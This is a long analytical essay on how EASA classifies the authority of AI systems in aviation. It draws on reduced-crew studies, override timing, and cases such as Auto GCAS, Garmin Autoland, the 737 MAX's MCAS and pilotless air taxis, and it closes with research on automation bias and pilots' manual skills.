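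### Partial authority and full accountability

EASA defines authority as deciding without the other party's approval, which does not clearly separate Level 2A from Level 2B. One of EASA's examples of Level 2A is an automatic landing system that continues the landing at decision height, where a crew must either continue or go around, unless the pilot overrides it. This system is at Level 2A even though it doesn't need the pilot's approval. Both levels also require that the pilot be able to intervene in the system's actions.

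The remaining difference between Levels 2A and 2B is how closely the pilot checks decisions. The pilot can cross-check every decision at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the system makes some in "relative independence". If Proxima answers a controller while the pilot is flying, the pilot can interrupt or correct it but is not expected to check each sentence first. "Partial authority" is best understood as giving up some of these checks while keeping the ability to intervene.

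The pilot remains accountable for the whole operation, just as a captain is already responsible for a flight on which a co-pilot makes many small decisions alone. However, a human co-pilot holds a licence, has passed the same kinds of tests as the captain and can be held responsible for mistakes. Software cannot be held responsible, so the responsibility that two people used to share would fall on the remaining pilot, or on the companies that built and operated the system.

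This arrangement is fair only if the pilot has a realistic chance to catch the system's mistakes. EASA chose Proxima's scenarios to keep the pilot busy with manual flying, so the pilot would have the least time to supervise Proxima when it was doing the most. EASA's conference paper acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The pilot's role would probably fail that test if the safety case depended on the pilot checking the radio, the route and the landing gear during a hand-flown approach.

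The manufacturer could instead make Proxima reliable enough to need few checks, but this conflicts with Issue 02, in which EASA initially rules out machine-learning components that include items at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding. A co-pilot that manages failures close to the ground would probably need level A or B for at least some of its functions.

### What the reduced-crew research tested

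European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in all turbojet aeroplanes and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, except for some turboprops under certain conditions. Manufacturers proposed to EASA two ways to reduce this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is only one pilot for the whole flight.

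EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) considered whether eMCO could be as safe as normal operations with two pilots. The researchers described how a two-person crew coordinates the flight, controls the aircraft, manages its path and handles unexpected events, then looked at how each of these would change with one pilot resting. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking). The other used an A350 simulator to study normal and abnormal operations.

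The manufacturers' case has some support in existing practice. European guidance already allows one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot may take control. The other pilot can therefore be alone at the controls for over an hour. The proposed eMCO periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. They could begin only if the automatic flight control system was working and no weather, airspace or technical problem was foreseeable that would end them early.

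These conditions make eMCO very different from Proxima's scenario. An autopilot failure in eMCO would be a reason to wake the second pilot, but Proxima's scenario has no second pilot.

Earlier research suggested allowing up to 35 minutes for the second pilot to get over sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. An airliner flying at 480 knots would cover 280 nautical miles in that time. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. But crews said they had difficulty working as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and partly because that pilot had not been following the flight. The researchers gave them no specific handover procedure, so a good briefing might solve some of this problem.

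The recovery period was also hard to enforce. Most participants in the experiments on handling failures struggled to follow the procedure, and several called a fixed waiting time artificial. The wait seemed especially unrealistic if the resting pilot was the pilot in command, because a captain who wakes up to an emergency is unlikely to wait for a set time before acting.

Planned handovers revealed no particular problems, but Rutten and colleagues warn that few pilots took part. Manufacturers had also not supplied details of the systems that would support handovers in the proposed aircraft, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

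### The conclusion and what EASA did next

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, within the limits of the research, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the unresolved risks included incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

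The researchers found that proof was missing. They did not establish how many more accidents reduced crews would cause or compare a human co-pilot with a virtual one. But the manufacturers wanted to remove an existing safeguard, so it was reasonable to expect them to provide the proof.

There is less evidence on flying a whole airliner flight alone. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) treated that idea separately and identified its risks only in a preliminary way. The eMCO results cannot settle the question, because they concern the cruise, with another pilot on board, while Proxima's single pilot would also have to land.

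EASA paused its work on rules for reduced crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA first wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, along with automatic safety backups. In his *Daily Memo*, Thierry Dubois of Aviation Week called the report a "change of heart" at EASA.

EASA is still preparing rules for AI that works with pilots. Its proposal of November 2025 covers human-AI teaming, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A Level 2B system could work in a cockpit that still has two human pilots. Starting there would let EASA see how well the system shares tasks and catches mistakes without replacing either pilot.

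### Manufacturers and pilots disagree

Manufacturers want to use fewer pilots on long-haul flights. They argue that existing automation lets one pilot manage long stretches of cruise, and they propose to make up for the absent pilot with help from the ground, cockpits that reduce workload and systems that detect incapacitation. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, AFM expects Airbus to continue its research and development despite the pause.

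Pilot associations welcomed the conclusion. The European Cockpit Association told the aviation magazine FLYER that the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA called the result a "clear validation" of pilots' safety concerns, though "not a final verdict".

According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, critics see the proposals for reduced crews as commercially driven. They have some grounds for this, since the plan is to use fewer pilots. But pilots' unions also have a financial interest, because they are concerned about jobs. Neither motive is evidence of whether reduced crews would be safe.

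The pilots are right that the study supports their concerns about cross-checking and incapacitation. It offers weaker support on whether better technology could solve these problems, because the researchers had little information about what manufacturers planned to build. The manufacturers could strengthen their case by letting independent researchers test their planned systems.

In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) compared guidance from the US National Academies with the problems that aviation designers face, and concluded that current automation is insufficient for effective teaming between people and AI. Van Droogenbroeck also worked on the SiPO report, so this is not a fully independent second opinion.

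A convincing trial would compare a crew of two human pilots with a crew of one pilot and a virtual co-pilot on the same simulated flights. The flights would include unexpected failures, misunderstood clearances and a pilot gradually becoming unwell. Researchers would need to measure how often each crew caught its own mistakes as well as how smoothly it flew, because a second pilot's cross-checks matter most on the rare flights when something goes wrong.

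## Where supervised automation becomes full authority

EASA's Issue 02 makes the end user's ability to intervene in the system's decisions and actions a "strong prerequisite" for all of Level 2. At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only for safety or security, after an alert, and at Level 3B the end user cannot intervene at all. Proxima, the imaginary co-pilot, would rise to Level 3 if it could land the aircraft after its only pilot collapsed, because nobody would then be able to intervene.

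EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. EASA calls the operator's authority "limited" but doesn't explain what limits it. The console might have only a button that ends the flight. It might allow full steering, but company procedures might forbid it except in an emergency. Or the operator might be free to steer any drone at any time, but have so many to watch that they notice a particular one only when an alarm goes off.

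In the last case, the level depends on staffing. A company with one operator per drone could claim Level 2B, since that person can monitor every task and intervene in every action. If each operator had twenty drones, the same software doing the same job would be at Level 3A. The concept of operations therefore has to specify the number of aircraft per operator before anyone can assign a level.

The distinction between Levels 3A and 3B has changed. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, which covered the 2021 consultation, describes Level 3A as overridable and Level 3B as non-overridable. By 2024, the distinction was whether an end user was present in the operation. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 allows for that user to be "remotely present".

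The 2021 and 2024 definitions differ on a supervisor who follows a flight on a screen but cannot change it. This is Level 3A under the 2024 definition, because the supervisor is present, but Level 3B under the 2021 definition. The 2021 definition seems better, because this supervisor could not prevent an accident. The phrase "remotely present" also leaves out a pilot who sits in the cockpit while a machine has full authority, as two pilots did over Colorado in December 2025.

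### Oversight by a distant person or a second machine

Proposed Issue 03 adds two kinds of oversight for Level 3, according to mefby's lay summary. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring, emulating an attentive human. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight. The summary is a personal essay on the opening chapters of a draft, so EASA's detailed requirements may be narrower than described here.

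Remote oversight has a weakness if it relies on the system to detect its own errors. If the runway-finding computer places the runway fifty metres too far to the left with high confidence, it sends no alert, so the remote supervisor has no reason to look. The alert would have to come from something other than the model that made the error.

Delegated oversight could provide that check. In the unattended landing, a second computer could compare the runway located by the camera with a satellite position and a stored map, and break off the landing if they differed by more than a few metres. The second computer would be nearly useless if it took its position from the same camera. Engineers could prove a lot about a simple overseer with fixed rules, but it would miss things a watchful person would catch, such as a fire engine parked on the runway. A learned overseer might spot the fire engine,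 but it would need its own evidence of reliability, and somebody would have to decide how to oversee it.

Article 14 of the AI Act also poses a legal difficulty. It requires that natural persons be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, and a computer is not a natural person. EASA has some room for interpretation, because the Act requires lawmakers to take its requirements into account in aviation rules instead of applying them to aircraft directly.

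EASA could also argue that people oversee such a system through its design. Guillaume Soudain, who now manages EASA's AI programme, told Aviation Week that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level, so that even Level 3B would not "fully escape human oversight". This stretches the meaning of "oversight", because the engineers who approved the aircraft three years earlier can't see the fire engine either.

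### What makes an override work

An override needs a control that works, a person who knows to use it, and enough time. Knowing to use it means noticing that something is wrong and recognising which control will fix it. The time condition is a simple inequality:

time available > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the aircraft to respond

Suppose a pilot is watching a computer land an aircraft. At a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, the aircraft takes about 43 seconds to reach the ground from 500 feet. If the computer lets the aircraft drift left at that height, the pilot has time to notice, think and go around. From 50 feet, the descent takes about 4 seconds, and the aircraft keeps sinking briefly after the pilot pulls up. The same override is therefore much less useful to the pilot at 50 feet.

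EASA's level definitions deal mainly with whether a control exists. In real systems, much depends on what people know and how much time they have to act. The cases below are the F-16's Auto GCAS, the Garmin Autoland system, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS, and two pilotless air taxis, EHang's EH216-S and Wisk's Generation 6.

Most of these systems would have no AI level under Issue 02, so applying the levels to them is a thought experiment, as it was with TCAS II. Auto GCAS, Autoland and MCAS are conventional software without machine learning. Wisk describes its decision-making software as logic-driven and based on procedures, which also suggests conventional code. EHang advertises its aircraft as intelligent, but it is unclear whether the certified flight controls contain a learned model.

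### Auto GCAS acts when the pilot can't

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and performance, then compares that path with a terrain map. According to Shapiro's US Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it flies a 5 g recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers of the Auto GCAS collision avoidance system gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would have little use for a system that pulled up every time the ground was near. The system therefore waits until the last instant to intervene, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account.

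In one case, Auto GCAS saved a student who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. According to a timeline quoted by Fighter Sweep, an enthusiast site, the instructor first called for the student to recover as the F-16 passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. Two seconds later, the aircraft was at 10,800 feet with its nose 55 degrees down. Auto GCAS began the recovery a little less than two seconds after that, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

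No human override could have worked. The student was unconscious at the controls, and the instructor, who knew what was wrong, had only a radio. Even if someone on the ground could have flown the aircraft remotely, they would have had to understand the emergency and act on it between two radio calls.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The counts probably differ because the organisations last updated them at different times. Both organisations helped develop the system and may be biased, but a surviving pilot who credits the system is fairly good evidence of a save.

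The count of saves doesn't include unnecessary activations, which matter just as much for deciding how much authority the system should have. Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 550 at the 95% confidence level (roughly 3 ÷ 1,670). This is a strong result for a system that acts only when the alternative is a crash, but it would be weak for a system that flew every landing.

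The pilot can override Auto GCAS, mainly to stop an unnecessary recovery. A pilot will certainly notice a sudden 5 g climb, but may have only a second or two to override it before any harm is done. The override is even less useful in a real emergency, because the pilot may be unconscious and, if conscious, should let the recovery continue. The system's safety therefore depends mostly on how high its threshold is for starting a recovery.

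Auto GCAS also reverses the roles in EASA's account of Level 3A, where the machine flies and a person takes over after an alert. In the F-16, the pilot flies and the machine takes over if the pilot doesn't respond to an alert. It is a working example of delegated oversight in which the machine supervises the pilot.

### Garmin Autoland and the passenger's button

Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft, many of which have only one pilot. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) explains that a passenger can start it with a dedicated button, or it can start by itself if it detects the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. Ryan's *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (2026) reports that some cabins have several buttons. A loss of cabin pressure can also trigger Autoland, because pilots without oxygen soon become confused and then unconscious.

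Once active, the system makes nearly every decision a pilot would make for the rest of the flight. It picks an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control, and flies the approach and landing. It then stops the aircraft on the runway and shuts down the engine.

Garmin says a pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot key or the autopilot disconnect button. But the operator of the first aircraft to use Autoland in an emergency described its function as "binary (all-or-nothing)", so a pilot who prefers a different airport apparently has to take back full control.

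The value of this override depends on who is awake. If the only pilot has collapsed, the passengers can still reach the button that cancels Autoland, and may have twenty minutes in which to press it. But they would probably not know whether the approach was going badly, and could not land the aircraft themselves if they cancelled Autoland. EASA's scheme would put a machine-learning version of the system at Level 3B for such a flight, even though the passengers could switch it off.

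### The King Air emergency in Colorado

Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, on a repositioning flight without passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it rapidly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator's statement.

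On the way, the emergency system broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated and that it would land in 19 minutes. Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* initially reported the incapacitation as fact. The operator said this was wrong and came only from the automated messages. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and the emergency system had been activated.

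The operator said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. The operator has an interest in presenting its crew as in command, but its account fits the facts that AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported soon after the event.

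Autoland started on its own, and the crew let it continue. They knew what was happening and had a control for stopping it and about 19 minutes in which to use it. Their oversight was much closer to EASA's "supervised" grade than to "non-supervised". Yet Autoland behaved just as it would have if both pilots had been unconscious, and its radio message described them that way.

A small design lesson from the false message is that controllers need to know who on board is overseeing the aircraft. Assuming incapacitation is cautious, and it gets controllers to clear the runway. But a controller who believes the message will not expect an answer from the cockpit, and so may not try to find out that two pilots are watching the approach.

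By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. That success shows that the sequence can work outside a demonstration, in bad weather, but it gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

### MCAS and the pilots who fought it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes even though conscious, qualified pilots were there to override it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

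Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines made the nose rise too easily. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

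At low speed, one MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes a little over nine seconds. The pilots could stop the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A single faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly for as long as the flight lasted.

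The aircraft had an effective override, a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor. When the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the accident, the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and reached their destination. On the next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who could not control the aircraft.

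The accident crew knew too little about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back on the control column interrupts opposing automatic trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. MCAS also trimmed intermittently, which looked different from the continuous trim runaway that pilots trained for.

Certification relied on the pilots anyway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not experience the stall warning that shakes the control column, or the airspeed and altitude alerts, as the accident crews did.

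Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing had described the result as catastrophic in an internal record. At the rate above, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

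The software was not the only cause of the crash. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor and the missing guidance, but also a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency.

The Ethiopian crew had more information because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the Lion Air crash. They used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying fast and badly out of trim, and air pressure made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. After the electric trim was reconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, which followed a bad sensor reading. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the final report paid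 too little attention to the crew's performance, including their control of speed.

Both criticisms can be right. The case matters for the three conditions because it shows that an override can lose its effect during an emergency. If the Ethiopian crew had cut off the electric trim early, they could still have trimmed the aircraft by hand. Cutting it off later stopped MCAS but left them unable to reverse the trim it had already applied.

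Boeing's redesign mostly limited the automation. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The changes also included better training, but the redesigned system relies less on pilots being fast and well informed. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

A learned version of the original MCAS might have looked like Level 2A, because the crew could stop every movement it made. Or it might not have been classified separately at all, because EASA tells applicants not to divide a system into small functions that the end user isn't supposed to oversee. MCAS was such a function, working unnoticed within the larger task of flying by hand.

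A function's level and its hazard assessment are not independent safeguards if both depend on the same doubtful assumption about what a person will do. EASA could fairly reply that the hazard assessment exists to catch such functions, whatever their level, but the assessment for MCAS also assumed that the pilots would respond.

### Pilotless air taxis

EHang's EH216-S carries two passengers with no pilot on board and no flying controls in the cabin. China's civil aviation regulator certified the design in October 2023, and in March 2025 it issued operating certificates to two companies for commercial passenger flights, initially for purposes such as sightseeing. The aircraft follows a preplanned route. EHang says staff in a ground control centre monitor the flight and can intervene in an emergency.

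Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, wants the FAA to certify a four-passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. The current design, Generation 6, first flew in December 2025. Wisk plans to have "multi-vehicle supervisors" on the ground oversee every flight and take control if necessary. Each would watch a few aircraft at once and mostly give instructions, such as a new route or landing site, instead of steering by hand.

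In both designs the passengers can't override the aircraft, so all three conditions depend on the supervisor on the ground. The supervisor has control only while the radio link works. They have sensor data and camera images but can't feel a vibration or smell smoke, so the cabin intercom, which lets passengers report these, is more important to safety than it might seem.

Time is harder to judge because the supervisor's attention is shared. Suppose one supervisor has three aircraft, and each needs attention for two minutes of every hour, at random times. When one of them calls for help, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs it is 1 − (29/30)², or about 1 in 15. That might be acceptable if most calls are minor. But emergencies are not independent. A thunderstorm over the city could affect all three aircraft in the same minute, and the supervisor would have to divide their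 attention just when each aircraft needed it most.

While the link works, a learned version of either aircraft would be at Level 3A if the supervisor stepped in only after an alert, or at Level 2B if one person closely watched one aircraft and could stop anything it did. If the link fails, no end user can intervene, so the aircraft has to continue or land by itself. Any sensible design includes this ability, and EASA bases the level on a system's highest capability, so a literal reading puts every remotely supervised aircraft with a good plan for a lost link at Level 3B.

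This would leave almost nothing in Level 3A. EASA presumably doesn't intend that, and could analyse the loss of the link as a failure instead of classifying it as a capability. Delegated oversight is another solution. If an independent onboard system took over the supervisor's job whenever the link failed, the aircraft would still have some oversight, though not from a person.

### Full authority for ten seconds

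Auto GCAS has full authority only over an F-16's path away from the ground, and only for a few seconds. It doesn't choose the destination, operate the weapons or land the aircraft. A pilot may fly for years without triggering it. Humans control the flight as a whole, even though the system briefly controls one function on its own.

A machine's authority therefore depends on which functions it controls, for how long, and whether anyone can override it. Autoland controls far more functions than Auto GCAS, and does so for perhaps half an hour. An EH216-S controls nearly all of them for the whole flight. EASA's highest-level rule still puts a learned version of each at Level 3 permanently, even on flights when the system does nothing, because the system can act when no end user is able to intervene.

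Manufacturers could reasonably complain that this penalises the uses of full authority that are easiest to justify. If the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is four seconds from hitting the ground, even a mediocre automatic recovery is better than none. A pilotless air taxi, by contrast, has to be compared with one flown by a competent pilot, which is a much harder standard to meet.

An emergency system helps only on the rare flights with an emergency, but it can activate by mistake on any flight. With 2,500 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year, one false activation per 100,000 flight hours would mean five a year, which might exceed the number of real emergencies. Strict treatment is right for the function that decides when to take over, but perhaps less so for the manoeuvre that follows.

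A separate emergency system would let the everyday assistant stay at Level 2, as long as the two shared no learned parts. Separating them would often be good engineering anyway, since a fault in the assistant would be less likely to disable the emergency landing. Levels apply to individual systems, not whole aircraft, so an airliner with such an emergency system would not become a "Level 3 airliner".

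It would help if applicants stated the scope of a system's authority alongside its level. "Level 3B, terrain avoidance only, for up to ten seconds" and "Level 3B, all functions, from take-off to landing" describe very different systems. EASA already asks for this information in the concept of operations, but anyone who sees only the level will miss it.

### Who answers for a Level 3 decision

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still leaves open who is accountable at Level 3. It suggests only that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action "in the case of advanced automation". In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that certifying intelligent machines is not enough, and that aviation also has to define the authority they operate under.

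People who work in aviation share the concern. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an earlier EASA survey on ethics in which 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one AI scenario. Their worries included accountability, safety, data protection and the limits of AI performance.

The King Air flight was an easy case because two pilots were awake. The operator cited their emergency authority under the American rule on the pilot in command. If Autoland had been heading for the wrong runway, the pilots would have been expected to stop it. If they had been unconscious, it would have made no sense to blame them for the choice of runway, and even less sense to blame a passenger who pressed the button.

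The three override conditions also suggest a fair rule for remote supervisors. A supervisor should be held responsible for failing to intervene only if they had a working control, the information to know they should use it, and enough time to act. If a Wisk supervisor missed an alert while helping another aircraft, the operator should be held responsible for assigning too many aircraft to one person. If the link failed and the aircraft's software chose a dangerous landing site, the manufacturer should be held responsible.

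A drawback of this rule is that each party can blame another. The operator will say that the manufacturer approved the staffing, and the manufacturer will say that the regulator approved the software. Compensation is easier to settle, because international air law already makes airlines pay for passengers' injuries up to a set limit without proof of fault. Lawmakers could do the same for air taxis.

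It is harder to decide who must explain a bad decision and who deserves punishment for it. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Individuals were hard to hold accountable even for MCAS, a fairly simple program with a documented history, and it will be harder with a model whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

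Regulators could settle part of the question in advance. The rule on the pilot in command works because everyone knows before take-off who that person is. A rule for pilotless flights could likewise require the operator to name one person responsible for each flight. It could also require the manufacturer to list the decisions that this person has no realistic chance of overriding and to accept responsibility for them.

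## How well people supervise automation at each level

Below Level 3, EASA's scheme relies on a person to notice and correct a system's errors. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an MCAS fault within about four seconds. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving people an automated aid, making it fail, and counting how many catch the failure.

### Missed failures and wrong advice

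Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people notice an automated system's failures. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand, while the system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. People caught fewer of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

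The researchers called this the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced "complacency" affects performance. The word is a little unfair, because someone with three jobs can sensibly spend less time on the one that automation usually handles correctly, and will still miss an occasional failure. For a regulator, the pilot's other jobs may matter more than the pilot's attitude. The single pilot in EASA's Proxima scenario is in much the same position as the volunteers who had several jobs at once.

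Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied two kinds of error that people make with an automated aid. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it. During the assisted landing, a pilot who overlooks a truck on the runway because the display gave no warning makes an omission error, while one who steers towards a wrongly drawn runway makes a commission error.

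In the experiment, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The other half relied on their instruments and performed better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that the aided students' response rate was far below that of the unaided students.

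This does not prove that the aid did more harm than good. A related report, *Automation*, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes omission errors to the presence of the aid, not to a general tendency toward complacency. But the aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends partly on how often it fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots respond correctly to 90% of problems without an aid, 95% when the aid works and 60% when it fails. The aid raises the rate of correct responses by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 30 when it fails, so it helps on average if it fails on fewer than one problem in seven. A regulator would also need to know whether the problems the aid misses are the dangerous ones.

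Adding a second person may not solve this. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation did not report and to follow its wrong directives. This counts against the argument that airliners need a second pilot for cross-checking, though it does not affect the argument that they need one in case the other is incapacitated.

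Training on automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation gave no warning. One likely reason is that trained people can check advice when they receive it, but to catch a problem without a warning they have to keep looking at everything.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible. The study gives little reason to think that making a pilot formally accountable for a Level 2B system will improve supervision.

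Pilots in the same study also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A manufacturer that tests its system by asking pilots afterwards what they checked could therefore overestimate how much they checked.

### Airline pilots without their automation

A supervisor who notices that automation has failed still has to take over the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether airline pilots could do this. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, each flew a simulator of that aircraft. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice, so the experiment measured what each pilot could do alone.

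The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only 2 said they ever practised with all the automation off. During the arrival, pilots without autopilot or flight director left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities.

Partial automation unexpectedly caused more speed errors when the pilots had to break off the approach. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 without the autopilot or flight director. Casner and colleagues suggested that the fast pace of this phase had overwhelmed the pilots. They had also seen speed errors during the arrival, and suspected that pilots might not fully understand the autothrottle when using it without the autopilot. EASA's descent example divides the controls in a similar way.

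The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management system, all but one could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. But 7 of the 16 either misjudged where they had to break off the approach or were in the wrong place at that point. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. None of the pilots had practised this kind of navigation recently.

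The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have identified them. The results, out of 16 pilots, were:

| | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
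| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed the faults, but many followed a faulty instrument anyway, so recording only whether they noticed would overstate how well they performed. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who cross-checked it. With the airspeed fault, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

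Casner's group also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76).

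These correlations fit the theory that pilots lose skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. But the correlations may instead arise because pilots who are less interested in navigation both daydream more and navigate worse. The experiment also had no earlier measurements of these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

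The experiments so far do not show whether supervision gets harder as a machine takes over more of the work. One theory is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Its supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which tested the theory.

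Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions, which range from acquiring information to implementing actions, or if it also took over a later function. The analysts ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation, then by how well people performed with them.

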